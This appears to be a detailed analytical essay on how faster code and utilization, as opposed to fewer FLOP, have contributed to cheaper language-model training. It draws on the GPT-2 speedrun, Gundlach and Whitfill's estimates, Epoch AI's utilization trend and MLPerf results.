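Contestants may change the architecture, optimizer, batch size and sequence length, but not the stream of tokens. Because the final loss varies from run to run, contestants must submit enough runs to show at the 1% significance level that the average loss meets the target. Run times also vary. When METR (2026) had AI agents try to improve on a record of 85.56 seconds, two of the models appeared to make progress, but repeat runs of their final code showed no gain.

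The measured training time excludes compilation, which takes around five minutes on the first run. Until the organizers banned it in early 2025, contestants could also turn on a compiler option that spent about 25 minutes searching for better settings and saved roughly 3 seconds of training, according to the documentation on Ecosyste.ms. In a run lasting months, such a search would easily save more time than it took, but here it took eight times as long as the training.

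Brunborg (2026) announced the latest record, 6.7 seconds, on October 28. *N-gram hinted language modeling* also lists nearly every record since January 2025 with the time each saved. The table shows selected records from both periods, and its last column is a judgement based on their short descriptions.

| Change | Time before and after | Speedup | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| New optimizer, Muon | 31.4 → 24.9 min | 1.26× | fewer operations |
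| Muon's extra work spread over the chips | 15.2 → 13.1 min | 1.16× | throughput |
| PyTorch 2.5 | 13.1 → 12.0 min | 1.09× | throughput |
| Activations in BF16 | 8.2 → 7.8 min | 1.05× | throughput |
| FlexAttention and longer sequences | 7.2 → 5.03 min | 1.43× | both |
| Fused kernel for part of each layer | 109.2 → 106.9 s | 1.02× | throughput |
| Table of embeddings for pairs of tokens | 104.9 → 99.3 s | 1.06× | fewer operations |
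| More layers in FP8, smaller attention vectors | 73.8 → 67.8 s | 1.09× | both |

### METR's classification of the records

With help from the coding tool Claude Code, METR sorted the records by how deep each idea was and where it came from. Ideas taken from papers or software libraries sped up training by 6.7×, ideas adapted from earlier work by 3.0×, and ideas invented in the speedrun by 1.6×. Shallow and moderately difficult ideas together sped up training by about 21×, which leaves a factor of roughly 1.5 in the total 31× speedup for deep ideas, including Muon. The early records came mostly from catching up with published research, and work on kernels and optimizers became more common later.

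These categories do not separate faster code from fewer operations. For example, METR counts both a PyTorch upgrade and a lower cap on the model's output scores as shallow, but the upgrade makes the code faster while the lower cap helps the model learn.

The speedup from FlexAttention is harder to classify. FlexAttention is a PyTorch tool that generates efficient kernels for whatever attention pattern a programmer specifies. METR credits the switch to it with a 30% cut in training time, which makes training 1.43× as fast. But the same record also replaced sequences of 1,024 tokens with sequences of about 64,000, which changes how much earlier text the model can use, and so how much it learns from each token. The published times are not enough to determine how much of the gain came from the faster kernel.

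Three of the four records that METR credits partly to AI agents mostly made the code faster. One improved how the chips share work, and the other two improved kernels. Each cut training time by 0.5% to 1.2%, similar to other records from the same months.

### Gundlach's count of operations

METR cites two analyses of how far GPT-2 training has improved, by Hans Gundlach and Parker Whitfill. Gundlach asked two AI systems, Claude and Codex, to estimate the training tokens and FLOP behind each record in the competition, then compared the fall in FLOP with the fall in training time. FLOP and training time fell at almost the same rate. Over the whole competition up to early 2026, everything other than FLOP savings made training only about 1.1× faster.

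The documented times and token counts allow a check that does not depend on AI estimates. By February 2025 the record was 3.0 minutes and 0.73 billion tokens, compared with 45 minutes and 10 billion tokens for llm.c. Time fell by a factor of 15.0 and tokens by a factor of 13.7, so the chips processed only 1.10 times as many tokens per second. The number of parameters used per token hardly changed, so the gain in operations per second must also have been close to 1.1×.

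That seems too low, given how many records came from faster code. The speedups from the three 2024 throughput records in the table multiply to 1.33×. Between early 2025 and March 2026, training time fell from 180.8 to 85.56 seconds. Speedups from the records in Brunborg's list that mention only kernels, data movement, communication between chips or a newer PyTorch multiply to about 1.17× over that period. Multiplying the two factors gives 1.56×.

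Both figures can be right, because Gundlach's is a net figure that combines the gains from faster code with the slowdowns from other changes. Many changes that save tokens also slow the chips down. Muon, for example, added work to every step, and the record that spread this work over the chips mostly reversed the slowdown. Smaller batches and extra connections between layers probably slowed the chips too, since they give them smaller operations to run. Engineers therefore had to keep speeding up the code just to hold throughput steady. The 1.1× is also uncertain, since a 10% error in the estimated FLOP counts could make it 1.0× or 1.2×.

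#### A baseline with little room left

Gundlach's main caveat is that llm.c was already well optimized in 2024, with fused kernels and FlashAttention. Its speed of 3.7 million tokens per second on eight H100s supports this, since Schwartz, an engineer who logged each step in speeding up the same model, reached about 3 million.

llm.c ran at 35% MFU on the H100s by the 6 × N × D count, which leaves out attention. Perfect code could have made it at most 2.9 times as fast in BF16. The FLOP savings had no comparable limit and reached about 28× by March 2026 (31 ÷ 1.1).

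The same program had run at 55% MFU on the A100s. An H100 has 3.2 times the BF16 peak of an A100, but the H100 machine finished the run only twice as fast. Utilization also fell when Dao moved FlashAttention-2 to the H100, so estimates that go back before 2024 depend heavily on which chip runs the old code.

#### Where the split breaks down

Speedups in more recent records are much harder to divide between faster code and fewer operations. One record cut the time from 67.56 to 39.9 seconds by combining at least six changes, including FP8 arithmetic in more of the model, fewer layers, a new optimizer, a very large lookup table and a way of launching a whole training step's kernels at once. Nobody can divide this 1.69× speedup without separate timings for each change.

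Brunborg's record raises a different problem, because it moves work off the GPUs. The machine's CPUs, which had been mostly idle, build a table showing which tokens follow each short sequence in the training data. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. This made training six times as fast.

Counting the GPUs' operations would show a huge FLOP saving but miss the work of building the table, which is largely sorting and looking up tokens. The table also covers 37 billion tokens, about 50 times as many as the early-2025 model trained on. The speedup is real, because the hardware and the target loss are unchanged, but it doesn't fit a split between faster code and fewer operations that assumes all the work is floating-point arithmetic on the GPUs.

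### Reworking the estimate for 2019–2024

Gundlach also used the largest GPT-2 model, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, to estimate how much throughput had improved before the speedrun began. OpenAI's original 2019 training run would have cost about $43,000 to $50,000 at the prices of the time. Karpathy's 2024 replication cost $672.

Part of the fall in cost comes from cheaper hardware. A TPU v3 device offered 420 trillion FLOP/s for $8 an hour, and Gundlach gives the H100 as 1,979 trillion for $3.44, so a dollar bought 11 times as much rated speed. The replication also needed about a third as many FLOP, mainly because it trained on better data and did not repeat the same text many times. Dividing by both factors leaves the gain from software:

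**$50,000 / (11 × 3 × $672) = 2.25**

However, 1,979 trillion FLOP/s is the H100's sparse BF16 peak. Using the dense peak of 989 trillion reduces the hardware gain to 5.5× and doubles the remainder:

**$50,000 / (5.5 × 3 × $672) = 4.5**

Starting from $43,000 instead gives 3.9×.

This remainder is a ratio of two utilization figures. If the original run processed 100 billion tokens, it needed 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Thirty-two TPU v3 devices running for a week could have done 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP at peak speed, so utilization would be 11%. The same calculation gives 43% for the 2024 run.

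An MFU of 11% is suspiciously low. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* notes that TPUs reach about 95% of their peak in isolated matrix multiplications, compared with about 60% for GPUs. The commenter doubts that better code could have made GPT-2 training ten times as efficient, but allows that the original run may have been very wasteful.

The run may also have processed more than 100 billion tokens. That figure assumes ten passes through the data, but OpenAI never published the number. Epoch AI considers 12 passes most likely, though its average estimate is around 20. Gundlach rejected 20 because it would have put the software gain below 1, meaning that software had got worse. That objection no longer applies with the dense peak, because 20 passes would then put the 2019 run at 22% MFU and the software gain at about 2×. A range of 2× to 4.5× therefore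 seems fairer than any single figure. It could be wider still, since Gundlach warns that both the prices and the number of passes are very uncertain.

### Why Whitfill's estimate is so much larger

Whitfill estimates that GPT-2 training has become 707 times as fast on fixed hardware since 2019. METR puts Gundlach's corresponding figure at about 75×, measured as a reduction in cost. The two nevertheless agree on FLOP efficiency, which both find has improved by about 1.6–1.7× a year. Over seven years this compounds to between 27× and 41×, so Whitfill's total implies a throughput gain of

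**707 / 41 = 17 to 707 / 27 = 26**

METR gives only Whitfill's total and the rounded annual rate, so this range is an inference. It fits Gundlach's description of Whitfill's early results, where throughput gains were substantial but smaller than FLOP savings. Gundlach's own total is consistent with about 30× from FLOP savings and 2.5× from throughput (2.25× before the speedrun and 1.1× during it). Using the H100's dense peak doubles the throughput part to about 5× and the total to about 150×, still far below 707×.

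Most of the remaining disagreement probably comes from the baseline. Whitfill's estimate compares old and new methods on the same hardware and counts the switch to BF16 as a software gain. On an H100, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic peaks at 67 trillion FLOP/s, about a fifteenth of the dense BF16 peak. Code that did all its arithmetic in 32 bits would leave the chip's matrix units idle, and standard attention would waste more time on memory traffic. A total throughput gain of 17–26× over such code is plausible.

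Gundlach's estimate uses the original run on its original hardware as the baseline. That hardware, the TPU v3, already multiplied matrices in BF16, and its rated speed of 420 trillion FLOP/s is for that format. The baseline therefore already includes the advantage of 16-bit arithmetic, and only better use of the chip can count as a software gain.

| Comparison | Old code runs on | Throughput gain |
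|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, 2024 to early 2026 | H100s, with code from 2024 | about 1.1× |
| Gundlach, 2019 to 2024, with the dense peak | TPU v3, its original hardware | about 2–4.5× |
| Whitfill, from 2019, inferred | the same hardware as the new code | about 17–26× |

Byrnes draws the same distinction in general terms. Developers put a lot of work into keeping utilization up as chips get faster and clusters grow. Because utilization barely changes from year to year, someone who compares only those figures would conclude that this work had almost no effect. Comparing old and new code on the same machine shows the effect.

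Whitfill's figure is suited to estimating how much slower training would be today with 2019 software. Gundlach's method is better for splitting the historical fall in cost between hardware and software, because multiplying Whitfill's 707× by a hardware trend that compares BF16 speeds would count the gain from the matrix units twice.

### Checking against nanochat

Karpathy's later project nanochat trains a small chatbot from scratch. Willison (2026) reports that it beat the largest GPT-2's average score on 22 tests after 3.04 hours of training on eight H100s, at a cost of about $73. Training the original had cost about $43,000, so the cost fell by a factor of roughly 600 in seven years, or 2.5× a year.

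Karpathy's figure includes the effect of cheaper hardware, so it does not support Whitfill's 707×, which holds the hardware fixed.

The project's documentation, hosted by Mintlify, gives the run's compute as 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and its length as 10,949 seconds. That is enough to split the 600× into three factors:

| Factor | 2019 | nanochat | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP needed | 9 × 10²⁰ | 4.33 × 10¹⁹ | 21× |
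| Utilization | 11% | 50% | 4.5× |
| Peak FLOP/s for $1 an hour | 53 trillion | 330 trillion | 6.3× |

The three gains multiply to about 590×, which matches the ratio of the two costs. Throughput contributes 4.5×, in line with the corrected version of Gundlach's estimate. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both calculations start from the same 2019 run and the same guess about its token count. If that run made 20 passes through the data instead of ten, the FLOP saving would be 42× and the throughput gain 2.3×.

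The new run's 50% is much more certain, since it comes from a known FLOP count and a measured time. It also limits the possible throughput gain in this comparison. For a 17× gain, the 2019 run would have to have used less than 3% of its hardware's peak.

Some of the 21× may come from the choice of test. The speedrun holds its training text fixed and scores models on how well they predict similar text. Nanochat trains on different data from GPT-2 and scores models on how well they answer questions, so training data that resembles the test questions can lower the FLOP needed without making the model better at everything.

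### What eight chips leave out

The speedrun's eight H100s sit in one machine with fast links between them. Each chip can hold the whole model, and the gradients that the chips exchange are small. A large run has to split its model over many chips and send data between thousands of machines, and much of its throughput engineering goes into overlapping those exchanges with arithmetic. Large runs also lose more time to failures. Beam lost 23% of its elapsed time to interruptions and other uses of the cluster, whereas a run of a few minutes rarely crashes and is easy to restart.

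Gundlach argues that much of this engineering makes larger models possible, rather than making existing ones cheaper to train. Some large runs would be impossible without memory-saving kernels and ways to divide a model between chips. A 124-million-parameter model can train without most of these techniques, so the speedrun's 1.1× is a poor measure of their value.

Some gains are also larger on the small model than they would be on a large one. Its output layer, which scores every possible next token, holds about 39 million of its 124 million parameters, or 31%. In Llama 3.1 405B, the same layer holds about 0.5%. Several speedrun records come from faster kernels for this layer and the loss calculation that follows it, but these kernels would barely speed up a large run. The layer matters enough in the small model that an unofficial record from January 2025 cut the time from about 3.0 to 2.77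 minutes by nearly halving the number of possible tokens, which broke the competition's rules.

FLOP savings may not carry over unchanged to larger models either. When the organizers used their October 2024 code to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the model matched GPT-2 of that size on one benchmark at $233 instead of $576, a gain of 2.5×. On the small model, the same month's code was 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as llm.c. The organizers expect some of the methods not to scale, such as the cap on the model's output scores. Other methods clearly do, such as Muon, which the developers of two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, adopted. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the most valuable algorithmic improvements are those whose benefits grow with compute, which a competition between runs lasting a few minutes is poorly suited to finding.

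One of the speedrun's tracks counts training steps instead of seconds, so a faster kernel or a better compiler doesn't improve the result. The AI company Prime Intellect tested autonomous agents on this track and found them good at tuning and combining existing optimizers but poor at coming up with new ideas.

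## Estimating the software gain across large training runs

The speedrun always uses the same hardware, but leading developers replace their chips every few years and build larger clusters in between. To estimate how much software has sped up large runs, researchers usually start by checking whether model FLOP utilization (MFU) has risen over time.

### Epoch AI's utilization trend

A run's training compute is the product of the number of chips, their peak throughput, the training time and the utilization, so growth in compute splits into growth in these four factors. Epoch AI measured the growth for models released since 2018. It excluded models fine-tuned from an existing one and kept those that were among the ten largest by training compute at release.

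For each factor, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the factor's logarithm over time, so the slope gives a yearly growth rate. It then repeated the fit on 500 random resamples of the models, in which some models appear several times and others not at all. The spread of the 500 slopes indicates how much the result depends on a few models. The last column below shows each factor's share, calculated from the median rates. Because growth rates multiply, each share is the logarithm of that factor's rate divided by the sum of the logarithms of all the factors' rates.

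| Factor | Growth per year (median) | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |
| Peak FLOP/s of the hardware | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |

Only 22 models had a utilization estimate. Among them, utilization grew by a factor of about 1.1 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.0–1.2. If it were included as a fourth factor, it would account for 7% of the growth in compute (0–12%). Epoch AI left it out of the main result because the data were poor and the effect was small.

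A software gain of 1.1× a year compounds to 1.8× over six years, though the interval runs from no gain to 3×. Training compute grew by 4.17× a year, or more than 5,000× over the same six years.

The three rates in the table multiply to 3.65×, and dividing the 4.17× growth in compute by 3.65 leaves 1.14×. This remainder is not reliable evidence of a utilization gain, because different models lack data for different factors. When Epoch AI multiplied the three factors for only the models that had all of them, the product grew by 4.27× a year, slightly faster than compute, leaving no remainder. Neither comparison is precise enough to detect a trend as small as 1.1×. Compute estimates based on a run's chips and hours cannot reveal a trend in utilization either, because they have to assume a value for it.

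### What a sample of disclosed runs can bias

Developers have more reason to publish their utilization when it is high, so published figures are probably biased upward. NVIDIA's internal clusters averaged about 20% in the review by Pedersen and colleagues, well below most published figures. This bias would raise the level of the trend line, but it would distort the slope only if the kind of run that developers disclose changed over time.

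Many of the early efficiency figures for large training runs come from papers about training efficiency itself, and the developers had tuned their systems for this measure. More recent figures often come from reports on open models, where efficiency is a side issue. That shift would make the trend in efficiency look flatter than it was.

The models have also changed. Many recent large models are mixtures of experts, which are harder to run efficiently than dense models, where every parameter works on every token. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives several reasons:

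- Each expert is small, so the chip gets many small matrix multiplications instead of a few large ones. Matrix multiplication took about 70% of the execution time for the dense Llama 3 405B but under 50% for DeepSeek-V3.
- Without optimization, sending tokens to experts on other chips and back can take up to 60% of DeepSeek-V3's training time.
- Sorting tokens by expert adds about 9% to a layer's time even after optimization.
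- Some experts receive more tokens than others, and the chips that hold the less popular ones wait.

Suppose a dense model runs at 41% MFU and spends 70% of its time on matrix multiplication. A mixture-of-experts model that spends 50% of its time on matrix multiplication would reach 29% MFU if its multiplications ran equally fast. A developer who switched to mixtures of experts and kept MFU at 41% would therefore have made a considerable software gain that would not appear in the MFU trend.

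### Disclosed utilization since 2019

The table gives utilization as a share of the chip's dense 16-bit peak. A commenter collected the figures for Megatron-LM in 2019, PaLM, MegaScale (ByteDance's training system) and Llama 4 in a reply to Steven Byrnes's essay on algorithmic progress. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a language model trained on A100s, reports both average and best utilization. Its numbers are consistent, since 235,000 chip-hours of pretraining at 21% of peak come to 5.5 × 10²² FLOP, close to the developers' total of 5.7 × 10²² for all stages.

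| Run | Chip | Number of chips | Format | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM, 2019 | V100 | 1 | 16-bit | 30% |
| Megatron-LM, 2021 | A100 | 3,072 | 16-bit | 39% |
| PaLM, 2022 | TPU v4 | about 6,000 | BF16 | 46% |
| MegaScale, 2024 | A100 generation | about 12,000 | 16-bit | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | H100 | 8,192–16,384 | BF16 | 38–43% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | H800 | 2,048 | FP8 | 35% |
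| Llama 4, 2025 | H100 | about 32,000 | FP8 | 39% |
| *Deep Ignorance*, 2025 | H100 | 128 | BF16 | 56% |
| *EngGPT2*, 2026 | A100 | – | 16-bit | 21% average, 31% best |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026 | B300 | 6,144 | BF16 peak | 21% steady, 18% average |

The rows for Megatron-LM in 2021, PaLM, MegaScale and Llama 3.1 are reasonably comparable because all four cover large dense models trained in 16 bits on thousands of chips. Developers count attention differently, which could still move each figure by a few points. The figures range from 38% to 55% and do not rise steadily.

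Megatron-LM in 2021 and MegaScale used the same generation of chips. MFU rose from 39% in the Megatron-LM run to 55% in MegaScale, a factor of 1.4, although MegaScale's cluster was four times as large. But the 2021 run reached 52% if recomputed operations are counted, so most of the gain could have come from avoiding recomputation.

The other rows are harder to compare. A single V100 never waits for another chip, and 128 H100s wait much less than 16,384 do. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 were trained in FP8 and reached only about 17% and 20% of the FP8 peak. DeepSeek-V3's figure is also calculated from total chip-hours, while Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 appear to cover only the time when training steps were running. Beam combined a recent chip with a mixture-of-experts model. In 2026, EngGPT2 reached about half the MFU that Megatron-LM had reached on the same chip five years earlier. A run's year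 is a poor guide to its utilization unless the model, the cluster and the team's experience are similar.

### Twenty times, two times or three times

In early 2026, Byrnes and a commenter publicly disagreed about the size of the software gain. Byrnes had estimated that optimizations for a particular set-up (kernels, number formats, ways of dividing the work between chips) had made training up to 20× as efficient. The commenter put the gain at about 2×, because the listed utilization figures varied by less than a factor of 2 over six years, from 30% to 55%. The commenter argued that most optimization at large scale only compensates for the extra communication in bigger clusters. FlashAttention's 3× applies to attention alone, and many other optimizations help only with running finished models.

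Byrnes accepted the data and rewrote the essay. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes agrees that utilization hardly changes from year to year and instead estimates the software gain on fixed hardware. Byrnes guesses a gain of 20× over an early, careless implementation, and perhaps 3× if engineers have already spent many months on the easy improvements.

Byrnes has no experience training language models and presents these figures as guesses, but we can check them against the limits of the hardware. If the tuned version of a program runs at 50% MFU, a 20× gain means the first version ran at 2.5%, and a 3× gain means it ran at 17%. Code that does all its arithmetic in 32 bits can easily run at only 2.5%.

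More carefully written code can also speed up by 3×, as in Dao's tests of FlashAttention-2 on long sequences, but this seems to require one severe bottleneck that a new kernel can remove. A run already at 40% utilization cannot gain 3× without a change of number format, because that would take utilization to 120%. Byrnes's 3× must therefore describe code that is much less efficient than what the largest developers use in production.

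The commenter's 2× and Byrnes's revised figures disagree less than they appear to. The 2× measures how much utilization changed, while Byrnes's figures estimate how much slower the same set-up would be without the engineering. Another commenter pointed out that the two are hard to reconcile from public data because engineers have to redo part of the optimization for every new chip, so better chips and better software usually arrive together.

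### Running the old software on the new chip

To measure what software adds when the hardware changes, one would run the old software on the new chip and compare it with the new software on the same chip:

**software gain = speed of new chip with new software / speed of new chip with old software**

Old software tends to perform poorly in this test, as FlashAttention-2 did on the H100. The best public example for a whole training program is llm.c, the speedrun's starting code. Its utilization fell from 55% on A100s to 35% on H100s, or 64% of the A100 figure.

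Suppose that every new chip has this effect on old code, and that engineers then restore MFU to 40%. The BF16 peaks are 312 trillion FLOP/s for the A100, 989 trillion for the H100 and, according to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), 2,250 trillion for the B200. The table gives speeds in trillion FLOP/s per chip.

| Chip | Speed with rewritten software | Speed with A100 software | Software gain |
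|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 125 (40%) | 125 (40%) | 1.0× |
| H100 | 396 (40%) | 253 (26%) | 1.6× |
| B200 | 900 (40%) | 369 (16%) | 2.4× |

Training is 7.2 times as fast on the B200 as on the A100. The new chip alone would have made it 2.95 times as fast, and rewriting the software contributes the remaining factor of 2.4. MFU is 40% in all three cases, so an estimate based only on MFU would put the software gain at zero.

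The 64% figure is a weak point in this example. It comes from one program that trained a very small model, and nobody has shown that the loss repeats with each chip generation. In practice, the loss would be smaller because old training code also calls NVIDIA's libraries, which the company updates for each new chip, so even a developer who changes nothing gets some new software. But the loss would be larger if the new software used the B200's 4-bit units, which a program written for the A100 cannot use.

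Growing clusters have a similar effect. In the MLPerf benchmark, 1,024 GB300 chips trained DeepSeek-V3 to the target loss in 8.03 minutes (NVIDIA, 2026). NVIDIA reports that 8,192 of the same chips took 2.02 minutes in the previous round, so eight times as many chips made training only about four times as fast. Some of this shortfall is probably not idle time, because bigger clusters usually process bigger batches and then need more tokens to reach the same loss. The larger system also ran software that was five months older. Even so, a developer that kept utilization constant while multiplying the size of its cluster would have had to recover much of the shortfall.

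*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports NVIDIA's tuned training speeds for DeepSeek-V3 as 368 trillion FLOP/s on the H100, 1,048 trillion on the GB200 and 1,233 trillion on the GB300. These are 37%, 42% and 49% of each chip's BF16 peak, assuming the GB300 has the same 2,500 trillion FLOP/s peak as the GB200. The tests force an even spread of tokens across the experts, which isn't guaranteed in a real run.

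They also don't isolate the software gain, because NVIDIA gives no speed for the H100 version of the code on the newer chips. That version had room for improvement. NVIDIA's later figures for this model imply about 260 billion FLOP per token, 17% more than six times the active parameters. Without that extra 17%, the H100 figure falls from 368 trillion to about 314 trillion FLOP per second, less than the 343 trillion that DeepSeek's own run averaged on H800s in 2024.

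### MLPerf results on unchanged hardware

MLPerf Training is the closest thing to a controlled comparison for current chips. Companies submit the time they need to train a given model to a given quality, which includes the time spent on any extra tokens that lower precision requires. Several companies have entered the same system in successive rounds.

The table compares the November 2025 (version 5.1) and June 2026 (version 6.0) rounds. The 72-chip times come from *MLPerf Training v6.0*, a blog post by the cloud company Lambda. For 512 chips, the earlier times come from NVIDIA, and the later time for Llama 3.1 8B comes from Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark*.

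| Task | System | November 2025 | June 2026 | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretraining | 72 GB300s | 14.25 min | 11.59 min | 1.23× |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretraining | 512 GB300s | 5.2 min | 4.64 min | 1.12× |
| Llama 2 70B, light fine-tuning | 512 GB300s | 0.40 min | 0.4 min | none visible |

Lambda reports an 18.7% improvement, measured as the reduction in training time, and credits it entirely to software. MLCommons, the consortium behind the benchmark, publishes the companies' own accounts of their results in *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), with a note that they do not reflect its views. Lambda's explanation is plausible because the system was the same in both rounds. But part of the gain may have come from training settings that reached the target with fewer tokens, rather than from faster code.

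Other companies' results add little independent evidence. Five companies' 72-chip systems finished the Llama 3.1 8B training run in 11.59 to 11.87 minutes. These times differ by only 2.4%, presumably because the systems all ran much the same NVIDIA software.

The GB300 was also new, having first appeared in the November 2025 round. Software for a new chip takes time to mature, as Google found with its TPUs, so extrapolating a yearly rate from the 1.12–1.23× gain over seven months would probably overstate the gains later in a chip's life.

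#### What NVIDIA changed

NVIDIA reports a similar gain for DeepSeek-V3 on the GB300, from 1,298 to 1,648 trillion FLOP/s in three months, or 1.27×. These are NVIDIA's own measurements, not two MLPerf submissions, but the company lists the main changes:

- Fused kernels, and a way of launching the whole training step on the GPU without waiting for the CPU, gave more than 8%.
- Faster routing of tokens to experts gave 5%.
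- Overlapping the exchanges between chips with arithmetic gave 8%.
- A more even division of the layers between groups of chips gave 4%.

The four gains multiply to 1.27×, which matches the total. The list also includes 8-bit arithmetic in the output layer and in attention, the latter without a separate figure. So some of the "software" gain on an unchanged chip comes from a narrower number format.

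The list also shows how closely vendors fit their software to the test. NVIDIA balanced the layers to suit DeepSeek-V3, which has three dense layers at the front and extra prediction layers at the end. A developer with another architecture would have to repeat that work. The same changes can also speed up one model much more than another. The fused kernels and the new way of launching steps made DeepSeek-V3 8% faster and the much smaller GPT-OSS 20B 93% faster.

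#### Records that mix several causes

Headline times are less useful than repeat entries. NVIDIA's best time for Llama 3.1 405B fell from 10 minutes to 7.07 between the same two rounds, a 1.41× speedup. But the number of Blackwell chips rose 1.6×, from 5,120 to 8,192, so performance per chip fell by about 12%.

Comparisons between chip generations are just as hard to interpret. NVIDIA reported that GB300s pretrained Llama 3.1 405B more than four times as fast as the same number of Hopper chips, the H100's generation. Peak BF16 throughput is only about 2.5 times as high, so the remaining factor of 1.6 must come from a combination of 4-bit arithmetic, more memory, faster links and better software. In the November 2026 round, NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as GB300s running well-tuned software. NVIDIA says reruns with newer software have since cut some of the Vera Rubin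 times further, but MLCommons has not verified those reruns.

### How much utilization can still rise

Model FLOP utilization (MFU) cannot exceed 100%, so a run with an MFU of u can become at most 1/u times as fast if the chips, number format and FLOP count stay the same. A run at 40% MFU can therefore become at most 2.5 times as fast. The practical limit is lower, and the table shows possible values for it.

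| Highest utilization assumed | Basis | Gain left at 40% MFU |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | rated peak | 2.5× |
| 80% | best speed of large matrix multiplications alone on an H100 | 2.0× |
| 72% | Google's tuned 500-billion-parameter model on 1,024 TPUs | 1.8× |
| 56% | *Deep Ignorance*, on 128 H100s | 1.4× |

For a large run on H100s, a software gain between 1.4× and 1.8× looks realistic. Reaching 80% utilization would require a whole training step, including its memory-bound operations and the communication between thousands of chips, to run as efficiently as one large matrix multiplication.

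NVIDIA's measured time shares suggest a similar range. If matrix multiplication takes 70% of a dense model's step, removing everything else would make the step 1.43 times as fast. For DeepSeek-V3, where the share was just under half, the limit would be slightly more than 2 times as fast. Larger gains would require faster matrix multiplication, and engineers have already worked most on those kernels.

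Epoch AI's trend would soon hit these limits. An MFU of 40% that grew 1.1× a year would reach 56% in about three and a half years and 80% in a little over seven.

A low MFU does not always mean that better software can speed up training much. *EvoSkillRec* (2026) measured an MFU of 1.43% for a video-ranking model on six A800 chips. The 70-fold speedup this implies in theory is not achievable, because such models mostly look up entries in huge tables. Lookups involve hardly any arithmetic, and no kernel can turn them into matrix multiplication.

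Switching to a smaller number format raises the maximum possible speedup. A B200 that delivers 900 trillion FLOP/s is at 40% of its BF16 peak, 20% of its FP8 peak and 10% of its FP4 peak, so the theoretical maximum speedups are 2.5×, 5× and 10×. Little of that increase is achievable, since measured speedups from 4-bit training range from about 1.2× to 2× before adjusting for any extra training tokens. NVIDIA's 1,648 trillion FLOP/s on the GB300 is about 66% of the BF16 peak but 33% of the FP8 peak, which leaves a possible further speedup of 1.5× relative to BF16 or 3× relative to FP8. Byrnes points out that the gains from smaller formats are also limited, because no format can use less than one bit.

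## Counting software speed in algorithmic progress and effective compute

Forecasts of AI progress often multiply two trends, the growth in training compute and the growth in what algorithms achieve per operation. A faster kernel lets the same chips perform more operations in the same time, so its effect belongs in the growth of training compute. But some researchers count such gains as algorithmic progress while others don't, so anyone combining their figures needs to know which gains each figure includes.

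### Why the standard estimate misses faster code

Ho and colleagues based their estimate on 231 language models tested on Wikipedia articles and newspaper text. For each model they used the loss on the test text, the publication date, the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. They then fitted a scaling law in which parameters and tokens become more productive every year:

**L = A × N^(−α) × e^(−a × t) + B × D^(−β) × e^(−b × t)**

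Here t is the number of years since a reference date, a and b set the pace of improvement, and the other letters are fitted constants. For the loss, the passage of t years has the same effect as multiplying N by e^(at/α) and D by e^(bt/β). Compute is about 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add up, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every

**ln 2 / (a/α + b/β) years**

The median estimate is that efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a gain of about 2.7× a year.

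This calculation does not include training time, chips or utilization. In their introduction, Ho and colleagues list FlashAttention among innovations in language modeling, but their method could not measure the time it saves.

Their estimate of growth in physical compute does include the gain. They estimate that between 2014 and 2023 algorithms contributed a factor of about 22,000 and physical compute grew about a million times, so effective compute grew about 22 billion times. Physical compute is the number of operations performed, which rose because of better kernels as well as more chips, faster chips and longer runs. The factor of a million therefore overstates how much more hardware developers used.

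Faster code can also be counted as algorithmic progress when it allows training on longer sequences. When Dao and colleagues used FlashAttention to train GPT-2 small on sequences of 4,096 tokens instead of 1,024, its perplexity fell from 18.2 to 17.5. If both runs used the same number of tokens, N and D did not change, and the formula would count the whole improvement as algorithmic progress. But the longer sequences need about 40% more operations per token in a model of this size (counting attention in full), and 6 × N × D omits those operations. The resulting error is probably small for the period up to 2023, since Ho and colleagues found broadly the same results when they varied how they handled context length.

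### Later estimates of algorithmic progress

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the individual innovations behind the 22,000×. They removed components from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach a fixed loss. The components they tested, together with estimates from other papers, accounted for a factor of less than 100.

Most of the remainder seems to come from two improvements whose benefit grows with compute. The larger is the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, to transformers, which nearly all language models now use. At the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the switch gives an extrapolated gain of 352×. The other improvement, a better balance between parameters and training tokens, multiplies that gain by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by another 2.6.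 The total is about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023. On a logarithmic scale, the two improvements account for 88% of the total.

Over eleven years, the older estimate comes to about 28 times this total, rather than the 6.5 times implied by Gundlach and colleagues' comparison. They compare their 3,360× over eleven years with Ho and colleagues' 22,000×, which covers only the nine years from 2014. Ho and colleagues' halving time of eight months gives about 93,000× over eleven years. A weakness of the new figure is that it extrapolates across several orders of magnitude of compute from models with at most 29 million parameters.

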